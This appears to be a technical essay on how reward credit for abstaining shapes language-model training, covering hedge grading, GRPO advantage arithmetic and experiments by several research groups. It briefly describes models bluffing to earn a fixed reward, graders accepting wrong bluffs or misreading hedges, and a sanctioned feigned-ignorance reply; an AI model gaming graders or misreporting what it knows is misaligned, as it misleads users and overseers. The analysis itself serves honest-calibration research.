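If developers want a model to hedge when it is moderately sure, the grader has to distinguish five outcomes. OpenAI ranks them, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order appeared in the first Model Spec, published in May 2024, and remained in the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list further updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the ranking, which is some evidence, though not proof, that it still stands.

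The ranking closes the loophole because a hedged answer scores lower than an unhedged one when it is right, and lower than abstaining when it is wrong. OpenAI applies the same order to a question about an MD5 hash, a string of characters computed from a text. For a well-known hash, the right string is fully acceptable, while the same string after "If I remember correctly" has minor issues. For a hash that the model hasn't memorized, a wrong string after "I believe it's" is a violation, and the wrong string without a qualifier is worse.

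To turn the order into a reward, a developer has to choose numbers. Take payoffs of 1 for right, 0.8 for hedged and right, 0.4 for no answer, 0.2 for hedged and wrong, and 0 for wrong. These are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI. Answering plainly then earns p on average, abstaining earns 0.4, and hedging earns

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

Hedging beats abstaining when 0.6p > 0.2, which means p > 1/3. Answering plainly beats hedging when 0.4p > 0.2, which means p > 1/2. The best policy is therefore to abstain when p is below 1/3, hedge when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and answer plainly when it is above 1/2.

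| Chance of being right | Abstain | Hedge | Answer plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.40** | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | **0.44** | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.62 | **0.70** |

Without hedges, the model would switch from abstaining to answering at a confidence of 0.4. With hedges allowed, it would hedge on some of the questions it would otherwise abstain on and some it would otherwise answer.

This behavior depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If the two hedge payoffs are changed to 0.7 and 0.1, the order stays the same, but the model should never hedge, because at a 0.4 chance of being right a hedge earns 0.34 on average, while abstaining or answering without a hedge earns 0.4. If they are changed to 0.99 and 0.39, the model should hedge whenever its chance of being right is between about 2% and 97%. Hedging is worthwhile only if a hedge earns more on average than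 the abstention credit when the chance of being right equals that credit.

A developer can base the numbers on how much each outcome helps or harms users, as with the credit itself. In the earlier example of a company's help assistant, a right answer saved an employee 10 minutes, a wrong one wasted 30 and an abstention had no effect. Suppose that a hedge leads the employee to check the answer, which takes 4 minutes and always catches an error. A hedged right answer then saves 6 minutes and a hedged wrong one wastes 4, so the outcomes fall in OpenAI's order. The assistant should hedge when its chance of being right is between 40% and about 87%. With only plain answers and abstentions, it should abstain up to 75%. Hedging makes many of its guesses useful, but only if employees check them, because a hedged error wastes the full 30 minutes if they ignore the warning.

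### How short-answer graders treat hedges

SimpleQA is graded by a ChatGPT model, which OpenAI provides with written instructions, the reply to be graded and the reference answer. EvalScope's *SimpleQA*, the documentation of a program that runs the test, says hedging is allowed if the reply includes the correct information. According to a web summary of the benchmark, also titled *SimpleQA*, a reply that contradicts the reference answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedged, and "not attempted" covers replies that neither give the full answer nor contradict the reference. A model therefore can't hedge a wrong answer to avoid having it graded incorrect, but it also gets no credit for honestly warning that the answer may be wrong.

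That definition of "not attempted" covers more than admissions of ignorance. Policy refusals, clarifying questions and vague but true answers also neither give the full answer nor contradict it, so the abstention rates for SimpleQA may include some of each. If OpenAI grades PersonQA the same way, some of o4-mini's missing answers there may have been refusals to discuss a person, which would explain part of the gap between its abstention rates on the two tests.

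Other versions of the test treat abstention differently. The *SimpleQA* from QCRI, a computing research institute in Qatar, scores the percentage of responses that are either factually correct or properly acknowledge uncertainty. This amounts to c = 1, so a model could get full marks by never answering. A judge first checks for an explicit acknowledgment of uncertainty, so the score also depends on how the judge classifies responses like "I don't know for certain, but I think it was 1929". Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* keeps the three grades but adds an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. That should leave fewer lists and half-answers for the grader to interpret, but it also removes most of the information about when a model would choose to abstain.

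There is little evidence on how often model graders misread hedges. Four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use a language model as grader. They warn that it may occasionally accept a wrong bluff as correct, but they don't give a rate. OpenAI estimates an error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA, but this concerns flawed questions, such as ambiguous ones or those on which websites disagree. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), the 1,000-question version by Google researchers that Epoch AI uses, corrected faulty reference answers and improved the instructions to the grader.

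Even rare grading mistakes can matter in training. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers as right, a guess earns p + 0.05(1 − p), and with c = 0.2 the break-even probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.16. With c = 0.05, the same mistakes cancel the credit for abstaining, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. If the grader instead treats one in ten hedged wrong answers as not attempted, then with c = 0.2 a hedged answer with a 0.4 chance of being right earns 0.412, while a plain answer earns 0.4. The difference is tiny, but it always favors the hedge, and nothing in the scoring of committed answers offsets it. A developer can look for such mistakes before training by writing a few hundred replies of each type, including wrong answers with every common form of hedge, and checking the grader's verdicts by hand.

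### When "I don't know" is honest

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right that a composer died in 1931, and the credit for abstaining is 0.65. Abstaining has the higher expected score, so the model writes "I don't know". Someone who is 60% sure of a date could fairly say this, but a reader will probably think the model has no idea, and might have wanted its guess.

The reply also depends on the payoffs. With a credit of 0.5, the same model with the same information would have answered "1931". "I don't know" sounds like a report about what the model knows, but here it means that the model chose not to answer. Other wordings better distinguish a lack of knowledge from a choice not to answer.

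| Wording | If the model has no leading guess | If it has a 60% chance and a 65% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | True | Defensible, but likely to mislead |
| "I can't answer that." | True, but gives no reason | Misleading, since it could offer a guess |
| "I'm not sure enough to answer." | True | True |
| "I have a guess, but it may well be wrong. Do you want it?" | False | True |

"I'm not sure enough to answer" is probably the best general wording for an abstention, because it is true in both cases and mentions a standard that the reader may not share. When the model has a guess, offering it on request is more helpful. But if the grader gives all four wordings the same credit, training won't favor the accurate one. To reward accuracy, the grader would need an estimate of what the model could have answered, which requires a separate test.

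OpenAI recommends "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when the model has no leading guess, and "I think" or "I believe" when it has one that could easily be wrong, so the model in the example should reply "I think it was 1931". OpenAI also says that deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding is lying by omission. A 60% guess could be such information. Combining high credit for abstaining with grading of committed answers therefore trains a model to abstain where OpenAI's guidelines would have it hedge.

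"I don't know" is less of a problem under the test instructions that Kalai and colleagues propose, because everyone involved can read it as "my confidence is not above the stated threshold". Users of a finished model haven't seen those instructions, so if the model keeps the habit from training, they will read the words in their ordinary sense.

Honesty also differs from being right about one's own abilities. *MASK*, a test Scale Labs made with the Center for AI Safety, counts a model as honest if its statements match its beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are true. By that standard, a model that underrates itself and says "I don't know" to a question it would usually get right is honest but mistaken. To find out what a model believes, Scale Labs asks a direct question three times without pressure and, if the answers agree, checks them against two related questions. If the answers vary,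 it concludes that the model has no stable belief. If a model's answers vary in line with its confidence and it names 1931 in 60% of them, it would name 1931 three times in a row only about 22% of the time. The test would therefore usually find no stable belief that "I don't know" could contradict.

An "I don't know" is dishonest when the model has the answer and hides it, but OpenAI allows this in a few cases. If a straightforward answer would reveal explicitly confidential instructions or dangerous information, the model should reply as if it did not know. In one example, a user describes steps for combining chemicals and asks whether the model knows of any use for them, hoping to confirm a recipe for a weapon. OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not aware of any such applications", which it calls a lie of omission. It reasons that a refusal would confirm the guess, and that an attacker could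 recover a whole secret by guessing one word at a time and watching for refusals. OpenAI expects such requests to be extremely rare in normal use. A grader that sees only the reply would still give it credit for abstaining, because it is worded like an admission of ignorance.

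## How reinforcement learning turns the credit into behaviour

The break-even rule describes which choice has the higher expected score. A training program compares the grades of sampled responses rather than calculating expected scores, and whether the model ends up following the rule depends on how the program compares those grades.

A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the program samples a group of responses and calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. The effect of the credit is easier to see without that step.

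### One update

Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question: two right answers, four wrong answers and two abstentions. With an abstention credit of c = 0.2, the average reward is 0.30. A right answer has an advantage of +0.70, a wrong one −0.30 and an abstention −0.10, so the update makes abstaining less likely. With c = 0.5, the average is 0.375 and an abstention has an advantage of +0.125, so the same responses make abstaining more likely.

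The sign changes because two of the six attempts were right, an accuracy of one in three, which lies between the two credits. In general,

advantage of abstaining = (share of responses that are attempts) × (c − accuracy of the attempts)

With c = 0.2, an abstention's advantage is 0.75 × (0.2 − 0.333), or −0.10. Training therefore applies the break-even rule to the group's measured accuracy, and the model doesn't have to state its confidence. With no credit, an abstention would have the same advantage as a wrong answer, −0.25, so training would discourage both equally. This fits the finding of Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, that training models with a right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention.

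A single group can mislead. If the model really has a one-in-three chance of being right, six attempts will include at most one right answer about 35% of the time, and with c = 0.2 each such group favors abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculated the average over all possible groups. In the notation used here, the total push toward answering in a group of n responses is on average

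(n − 1) × h × (1 − h) × (p − c)

where h is the chance that the model attempts an answer and p is its chance of being right when it does. The unlucky groups average out, and the direction depends only on whether p is above or below c. The product h × (1 − h) is largest when the model abstains half the time and falls to zero when it always answers or always abstains.

The update also changes p, because it makes right answers more likely than wrong ones. A model whose accuracy starts slightly below the credit may therefore improve enough to make answering worthwhile before it stops answering. Bottman and Oblomkov demonstrated this with logic puzzles. The model could make an unproved claim for a fixed reward, or attempt a response that earned a larger reward only if a checking program accepted it. The fixed reward works like an abstention credit, except that the model earned it by bluffing instead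 of admitting it didn't know.

In four runs, the average reward for an attempt was initially 5% lower than the fixed reward. The model at first made fewer attempts in all four, but it ended up attempting 68% to 85% of the puzzles on which the claim was false. In four matching runs, a lottery rewarded attempts at the model's starting success rate, whether or not they were valid, and the model almost stopped making attempts. Both sets of runs started with the same average rewards, so this is good evidence that the model's improvement made the difference. But when the reward for attempts was 20% lower than the fixed reward, the model stopped making them even with the checking program.

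### Dividing by the standard deviation

If six of the eight responses are wrong and two are abstentions, the average reward is c/4, so an abstention has an advantage of 0.75c and a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25c. A smaller credit therefore pushes the model less strongly towards abstaining.

The standard deviation of these rewards is about 0.433c. Dividing by it gives an abstention an advantage of 0.75c/0.433c, or about +1.73, and c cancels out. On questions that the model always gets wrong, a credit of 0.01 therefore encourages abstention as strongly as a credit of 0.9. If c is exactly 0, all eight responses earn the same reward and the program makes no update.

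| Responses | Credit c | Right | Wrong | Abstention | Abstention after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0.2 | +0.70 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0.5 | +0.625 | −0.375 | +0.125 | +0.30 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0.01 | none | −0.0025 | +0.0075 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0.2 | none | −0.05 | +0.15 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0.5 | none | −0.125 | +0.375 | +1.73 |

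The figure varies slightly with the software. Programs that use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, give about +1.62. Many programs also add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only if the credit is about as small as the constant.

A strong push toward abstaining is harmless on a question the model cannot answer, but a question worth attempting can produce the same mix of wrong answers and abstentions by bad luck. With a one-in-three chance of being right, six attempts will all be wrong about 9% of the time. After division by the group's standard deviation, each abstention in such a group has an advantage of +1.73, compared with −0.24 in a typical group with two right answers and c = 0.2, so one unlucky group outweighs seven typical ones.

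Averaging over every possible number of right answers among six attempts gives the total effect. With c = 0.2 and division, the chance of being right above which training favors answering rises from 20% to about 30%. By symmetry, with c = 0.8 this threshold falls from 80% to about 70%. With c = 0.5, the credit Wei and colleagues used, it stays at 50%.

Bottman and Oblomkov calculated a similar distortion for their puzzles, on which about 77% of the model's attempts succeeded. Without dividing rewards by their spread within a group, training should favor attempts as long as the fixed reward for abstaining is less than about 77% of the reward for a valid attempt. With division, it would favor them until the two rewards were equal. When every attempt in a group succeeds and the two rewards are nearly equal, dividing by the small spread magnifies the push toward attempting. Bottman and Oblomkov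 trained only without division, so the prediction for division is untested.

### When the model rarely answers

The distortion is greatest when a model has almost stopped answering. Suppose one of the eight responses is an answer and the other seven are abstentions. If the answer is right, it earns 1 − c more than the abstentions, and if it is wrong, it earns c less. Che and colleagues show that once rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation, a lone answer among G responses has an advantage of +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the size of the reward. For a group of eight, the advantage is ±2.65.

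The average push toward answering is then

p × √(G − 1) − (1 − p) × √(G − 1) = (2p − 1) × √(G − 1)

which is positive only if p is above 1/2. The break-even probability has moved to 1/2 whatever the credit. This applies once the model answers much less often than once per group. If it answers 1% of the time, for example, more than 96% of the groups of eight that contain any answer contain exactly one.

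Che and colleagues emphasize this effect under large penalties. With an error penalty of 4.5, which corresponds to a credit of about 0.82, a model should abstain on a question it has a 70% chance of getting right. Training discourages the model from answering such a question when it answers often, but encourages it to answer when it rarely does. According to their analysis, the model would settle at answering about 1/G of the time, where G is the group size. The developer's choice of group size would then partly set the abstention rate, probably unintentionally.

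They also tested the arithmetic on trivia questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Once answers were rare, the push was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which the change began by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. The experiment trained only a switch with four adjustable numbers that decided whether to answer, and the rest of the model stayed fixed. The result supports the formula but is weaker evidence of how often a fully trained model would answer.

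For credits below 0.5, the same formula implies the opposite error. Suppose c = 0.2 and the model has a 40% chance of being right, so it should answer. Without division, a lone answer among seven abstentions has an average advantage of +0.175, which encourages answering. With division, the average is −0.53, which discourages it. This inference from the formula is untested, since Che and colleagues tried only penalties of 1 or more, equivalent to credits of at least 0.5.

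If the inference is right, the result of training depends on how often the model answers at the start. When every possible group of eight is counted, again with c = 0.2, a 40% chance of being right and division, training favors answering if the model answers more than about 23% of the time and abstaining if it answers less often. Two models with the same knowledge and the same credit could then diverge, with one learning to answer and the other to abstain. A small credit is meant to prevent only hopeless guesses, but it could also make a model that already abstains too much abstain even more.

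The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's average and skip the division. Che and colleagues show that the break-even probability then stays at its intended value no matter how often the model answers. Bottman and Oblomkov trained this way throughout and cite other researchers who omit the division so that the abstention reward sets a particular confidence threshold.

### Which changes to the payoffs matter

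Adding the same amount to every reward has no effect on GRPO, because the group's average rises by that amount too. For example, adding 1 to rewards of 1, 0 and −1 gives 2, 1 and 0, and every advantage stays the same. But if abstentions don't receive a bonus for ending with a properly formatted answer, that bonus raises the reward for answering relative to abstaining.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number keeps the sign of every advantage but changes its size, unless the program divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the multiplication. The size matters when training includes a KL anchor, a term that penalizes the model for moving away from the model it started from. Without that division, doubling the rewards but not the anchor's strength makes the anchor half as strong relative to the rewards.

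The difference can be large near the break-even point. Che and colleagues analyze a simplified model that can adjust its odds of answering each question independently. Without division, training ends at

final log-odds = starting log-odds + (average gain from answering) / β

Here the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of answering and the chance of abstaining, and β is the anchor's strength. Suppose the model starts by answering 88% of the time, has an 85% chance of being right when it answers, and trains with c = 0.9 and β = 0.05. With payoffs of 1 for a right answer, 0.9 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, answering earns 0.05 less on average than abstaining, and the model ends up still answering 73% of the time. The equivalent penalty of 9 for a wrong answer makes every difference between payoffs ten times as large. Answering then earns 0.5 less on average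 than abstaining, and the model ends up answering about 0.03% of the time.

The model should abstain under either set of payoffs, but the smaller payoffs are too small to overcome the anchor. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as a typical range for β, so the example uses a strong anchor. At β = 0.001, the model would almost stop answering in both cases. Real models also share their weights across questions, so an update on one question changes the model's behavior on others, which is part of how a model can drift into abstaining on nearly everything.

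Other reward terms can change the credit itself. Wei and colleagues experimented with a bonus for good reasoning on top of their payoffs of 1, 0 and −1. Before training, the reasoning score averaged 92% for right answers, 12.1% for wrong ones and 0% for abstentions. If the bonus were half the score, the average payoffs would become 1.46 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −0.94 for a wrong answer. The effective credit would be

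0.94 / (1.46 + 0.94) = 0.39

instead of the intended 0.5. If the developer had started from the equivalent payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0 and added the same bonus, the effective credit would have been 0.31.

Wei and colleagues' model abstained on about 26% of questions in their main benchmark with the added bonus and 24% without it, although a lower effective credit should lead to fewer abstentions. The bonus may have been too small to matter, or the reasoning scores may have changed during training. A developer can check whether the effective credit has fallen by calculating the average total reward for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at several points in a run.

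### A model that never abstains

The credit can influence training only if the model abstains in some of its samples. If all eight responses to a question are attempts, the program compares only right answers with wrong ones, so raising the credit from 0.2 to 0.9 would make no difference.

If a model abstains once in 10,000 responses, a run of 100 updates with Bottman and Oblomkov's settings, which were 64 questions per update and groups of eight responses, would include only about five groups with an abstention. Some training programs discard groups in which every response earns the same reward and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the average effect of the reward per response generated unchanged, so it doesn't solve the problem of rare abstentions.

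An easy way to get more abstentions is to invite them in the prompt. For the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, Bottman and Oblomkov told the model to write "I don't know" on the final line if it was not sure. Before training, it abstained on 2% of the test problems. If that rate were the same for every question, about 15% of groups of eight answers would contain an abstention. That was enough for the model to learn to abstain under a high penalty.

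Alternatively, before reinforcement learning begins, a developer can fine-tune the model on examples of abstaining on questions it can't answer. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each question and, if none was right, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They used these examples only to train separate models for comparison, but the same method would work for preparing a model for reinforcement learning.

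Their results also show that fine-tuning can make a model abstain too often. Without web search, this fine-tuning reduced the wrong answers of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, from 61.4% to 11.3% on average across four benchmarks, but it also reduced right answers from 22.7% to 9.8%. The labels alone don't explain the lost right answers, since a question the model has even a 1% chance of answering correctly would get at least one right answer in 256 attempts about 92% of the time. The model seems to have learned to abstain on many questions unlike those in its examples.

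Reinforcement learning from that point would have the reverse exploration problem, because the model answered only about 21% of the questions and many groups would contain few answers to learn from. With a small credit and division by the standard deviation, training might then discourage answers that were worth giving. Bottman and Oblomkov describe a method called KARL, whose developers found that a fixed three-outcome reward locked in the model's early habit of abstaining too often. KARL therefore has a separate exploration stage before it teaches the model when to abstain.

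A developer needs far fewer abstentions than this fine-tuning produced. If a model abstains on 8% to 9% of its responses to a question, about half of all groups of eight responses will include at least one abstention, and most of the other responses in those groups will still be answers.

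## What happened when researchers varied the credit

As the credit for "I don't know" rises, a model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones should gradually abstain on more questions. If it can't tell them apart, it should answer everything until the credit exceeds its accuracy, then answer nothing. Several groups have shown how closely real models follow either pattern by training copies of one model with different credits.

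### Where abstention takes over

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions. They added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option and told the models to choose it unless they were certain. They used GRPO with groups of eight responses and about 8,000 questions. The table shows their abstention rewards of −0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.3 as credits.

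| Credit c | Granite right | Granite wrong | Granite abstained | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 6% | 78% | 55.7% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10.3% | 41% |

Before training, and without the fifth option, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen got 67.5%. Jha and colleagues don't compare these figures with the credits, but the figures fit the break-even rule well. Granite's accuracy lies between the credits of 0.375 and 0.5, and its abstention rate rose from 7% to 78% between those two credits. Qwen's accuracy was above all four credits, and it answered most questions at each one.

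Jha and colleagues recommend abstention rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3, equivalent to credits from 0.375 to 0.65. The top of that range made Granite abstain on everything, so a credit that suits one model can fail for another, even on the same questions.

The test set had around 100 questions, so each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points. That is too much noise to distinguish 6.5% from 7% or to measure Qwen's gradual rise precisely, but it can't explain a jump of 71 points.

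Bottman and Oblomkov calculated in advance the error penalty at which the model should switch from answering to abstaining. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so answering and abstaining should earn the same at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34, which corresponds to a credit of 0.70. They trained the model for 100 updates with penalties above and below 2.34 and tested it on 500 other problems.

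| Error penalty | Multiple of 2.34 | Credit c | Runs | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 4 | 0.90 | 2 | at least 99% |

The untrained model abstained on 2% of the problems. In the two runs with the highest penalty, the trained model abstained even on every problem the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts.

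At a penalty of 2.93, the model needed 75% accuracy for answering to score better than abstaining. It started at 70%, so it should have stopped answering, but it kept answering because its accuracy rose in time, as the model's did on the logic puzzles. Within 40 updates, it was right on more than 75% of the training problems it answered and was still answering most of them, so later updates favored answering. At a penalty of 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy. It reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other before it stopped answering, and it could not improve further without answers to learn from.

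Accuracy would also have risen if the model had just dropped the hard problems. Bottman and Oblomkov checked for this in the runs with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly abstained. In one of them, accuracy still rose from 71% to 79% in 40 updates, so the model more likely improved. However, they didn't repeat the lottery control from their logic puzzles. Only one run used the penalty of 2.93, and the switch could be anywhere between 2.93 and 9.4.

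Across Bottman and Oblomkov's seven experimental conditions, no run collapsed when its starting success rate was above the break-even point, but some runs that started slightly below it didn't collapse either. The starting success rate therefore predicts which credits are safe better than it predicts which cause collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite concurrent work by Arora and colleagues, who observed that a model can learn a useful policy when the reward for a safe fallback is below the model's success rate.

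Mohamadi and colleagues tried higher penalties on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which the solver reads statements from five to seven islanders and works out who always tells the truth and who always lies. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around update 80, but on only 10% by update 300. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything.

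The model trained with a penalty of 20 collapsed even though a model of the same size could learn a much better policy. When Mohamadi and colleagues took the copy trained with a penalty of 10 and graded it with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while abstaining every time earns 0.

The rule for overlong responses may have contributed. A response longer than 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) received half the penalty for an error, and the untrained model exceeded that limit on about 90% of the hard puzzles and 25% of the easy ones. At an error penalty of 20, each overlong response lost 10 points, while a quick "I don't know" lost none. Early in training, attempts therefore scored badly partly because they were long.

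### Which questions the models gave up

A high abstention rate is only useful if the model abstains on questions it is likely to get wrong. In Bottman and Oblomkov's run with a penalty of 2.93, abstentions fell mainly on harder problems. The model abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the others. But the penalty mostly switched the model between answering and abstaining on the whole set of problems. At the lower penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its original success rate was below the break-even probability, and at 9.4 it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

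Results on the medical exam were slightly better. At c = 0.5, Granite answered only about a fifth of the questions but got 71% of those right, compared with 47% when it had to answer everything. At c = 0.65, Qwen got 82% of its answers right. Both models could pick out questions they were more likely than usual to get right.

Even so, Granite had little to gain from this ability at the highest credit, 0.65. It scored 0.65 per question by abstaining on everything, and it would have scored about 0.66 if it had kept its behavior from c = 0.5. By the grader's standard, total abstention was therefore practically as good as answering selectively, even though it looks like a failure.

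Qwen3.5-4B separated its questions much better in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment with competition mathematics. The table shows results for the five copies trained at fixed penalties and tested on 2,538 problems, with 16 responses per problem.

| Error penalty | Credit c | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
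| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 avoided about six errors for each right answer lost. The trade-off was much worse at higher penalties. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lost nearly eight right answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile only if an error does about eight times as much harm as a right answer does good.

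Training with the same penalty used for grading also didn't always give the best score. On these figures, when an error loses 2 points, the copy trained at 1 averages 0.751 per problem and the copy trained at 2 averages 0.737. When an error loses 5 points, the copy trained at 1 averages 0.564 and the copy trained at 5 averages 0.557. These gaps are small and could come from chance differences between runs. Mohamadi and colleagues also used the same problems to pick each copy's best checkpoint, which may have raised all the scores a little. But a developer who wants a credit of 0.67 or 0.83 has reason to try training at 0.5 as well.

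On the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues report that model copies trained at penalties of 1 to 5 abstained on 5% to 10% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones, and got fewer than 2% wrong. The copies never saw the difficulty labels, so they must have inferred difficulty from the puzzles or from their own attempts. The exact rates are doubtful, because a caption in the paper's appendix gives abstention rates near zero for the same penalties.

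Mohamadi and colleagues also combined copies trained with different penalties. They asked the most cautious copy first and passed the question to the next one whenever a copy abstained. On the puzzles, a chain of five copies got 88.1% right with 2.2 queries on average, compared with 84% for the copy trained without a penalty. On competition mathematics, a chain that left out the copy trained without a penalty got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The copy trained at a penalty of 1 did nearly as well alone, with 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong, so the chain added little.

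### Teaching a model to abstain before rewarding it

Credit for abstaining can't influence a model that never abstains. Jha and colleagues saw this with Granite on MATH, a set of competition problems that require a written answer. Granite abstained on 0.03% of them, even though the prompt included that option, so only about one group of eight responses in 400 would contain an abstention. Reinforcement learning with c = 0.375 raised its share of right answers from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never abstained.

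They then fine-tuned Granite to say "I don't know" on the problems it had got wrong, and applied reinforcement learning with twelve different credits. The table shows seven of them.

| Credit c | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 25.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% |
| 0.10 | 32.4% | 60.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.20 | 25.2% | 48.8% | 26.0% |
| 0.25 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| 0.375 | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% |
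| 0.50 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 96.1% |
| 0.625 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 98.2% |

Raising the credit now made the fine-tuned model abstain more often, and the steepest rise again came when the credit was close to the model's accuracy. At the lowest credit, the model was right on about 27% of the problems it answered. Abstentions rose from 26% to 81% as the credit went from 0.20 to 0.375.

But the fine-tuning seriously hurt the model's performance. The model that never abstained got 66% of problems right, so it scores 0.66 per problem whatever the credit for abstaining. The fine-tuned model scored lower at all twelve credits, with 0.32 at c = 0.25 and 0.62 at c = 0.625.

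Jha and colleagues also tried replacing a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know". After this fine-tuning, Granite's abstentions on the medical exam rose from 3% to 73% as the credit went from 0.25 to 0.5. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed between 34% and 49%, with no clear upward trend, compared with 71% at a credit of 0.5 without the fine-tuning. The random labels probably taught the model to abstain more often but didn't help it recognize when it should.

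In one set of runs, changing the credit had little effect on abstention. Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned Granite to abstain on the medical questions it had got wrong. After reinforcement learning, its abstention rate was 4%, 8%, 7% and 5% at credits of 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.55. They blame the fine-tuning, saying that it left about 60% of answers as "I don't know" and that the model couldn't recover from this. That doesn't fit their results, since the final models rarely abstained and got 46% to 48% of the questions right, about the same as untrained Granite.

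A shortage of abstentions doesn't seem to explain it either. Without any fine-tuning, Granite started with 6.6% abstentions on the same exam and reached 78% at c = 0.5. The abstentions might have been concentrated on a few questions, leaving most groups with none, but testing this would require each question's abstention rate before reinforcement learning.

### Comparisons with right-or-wrong reward

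Wei and colleagues compared only two levels of credit. Their TruthRL method, published in 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is equivalent to c = 0.5. The comparison runs gave −1 for abstentions as well, so c = 0. The researchers trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. The table shows averages over the four sets, from the 2025 version of the paper.

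| Model | Documents | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | right or wrong only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | three-outcome | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | no | right or wrong only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | no | three-outcome | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | right or wrong only | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
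| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | three-outcome | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | yes | right or wrong only | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | yes | three-outcome | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Training on the three-outcome reward avoided three to eight errors for every right answer lost. Wei and colleagues score each model's truthfulness as its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones. This is the same as the three-outcome reward, so it isn't surprising that training on that reward produced the best score.

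A fairer comparison values an abstention as a fraction of a right answer. On the figures in the table, the three-outcome model is better than the model that always answers once that fraction exceeds a threshold between 0.12 and 0.22, depending on the model and whether it had documents. This threshold is low enough to make the three-outcome reward the better choice in most uses where errors do harm.

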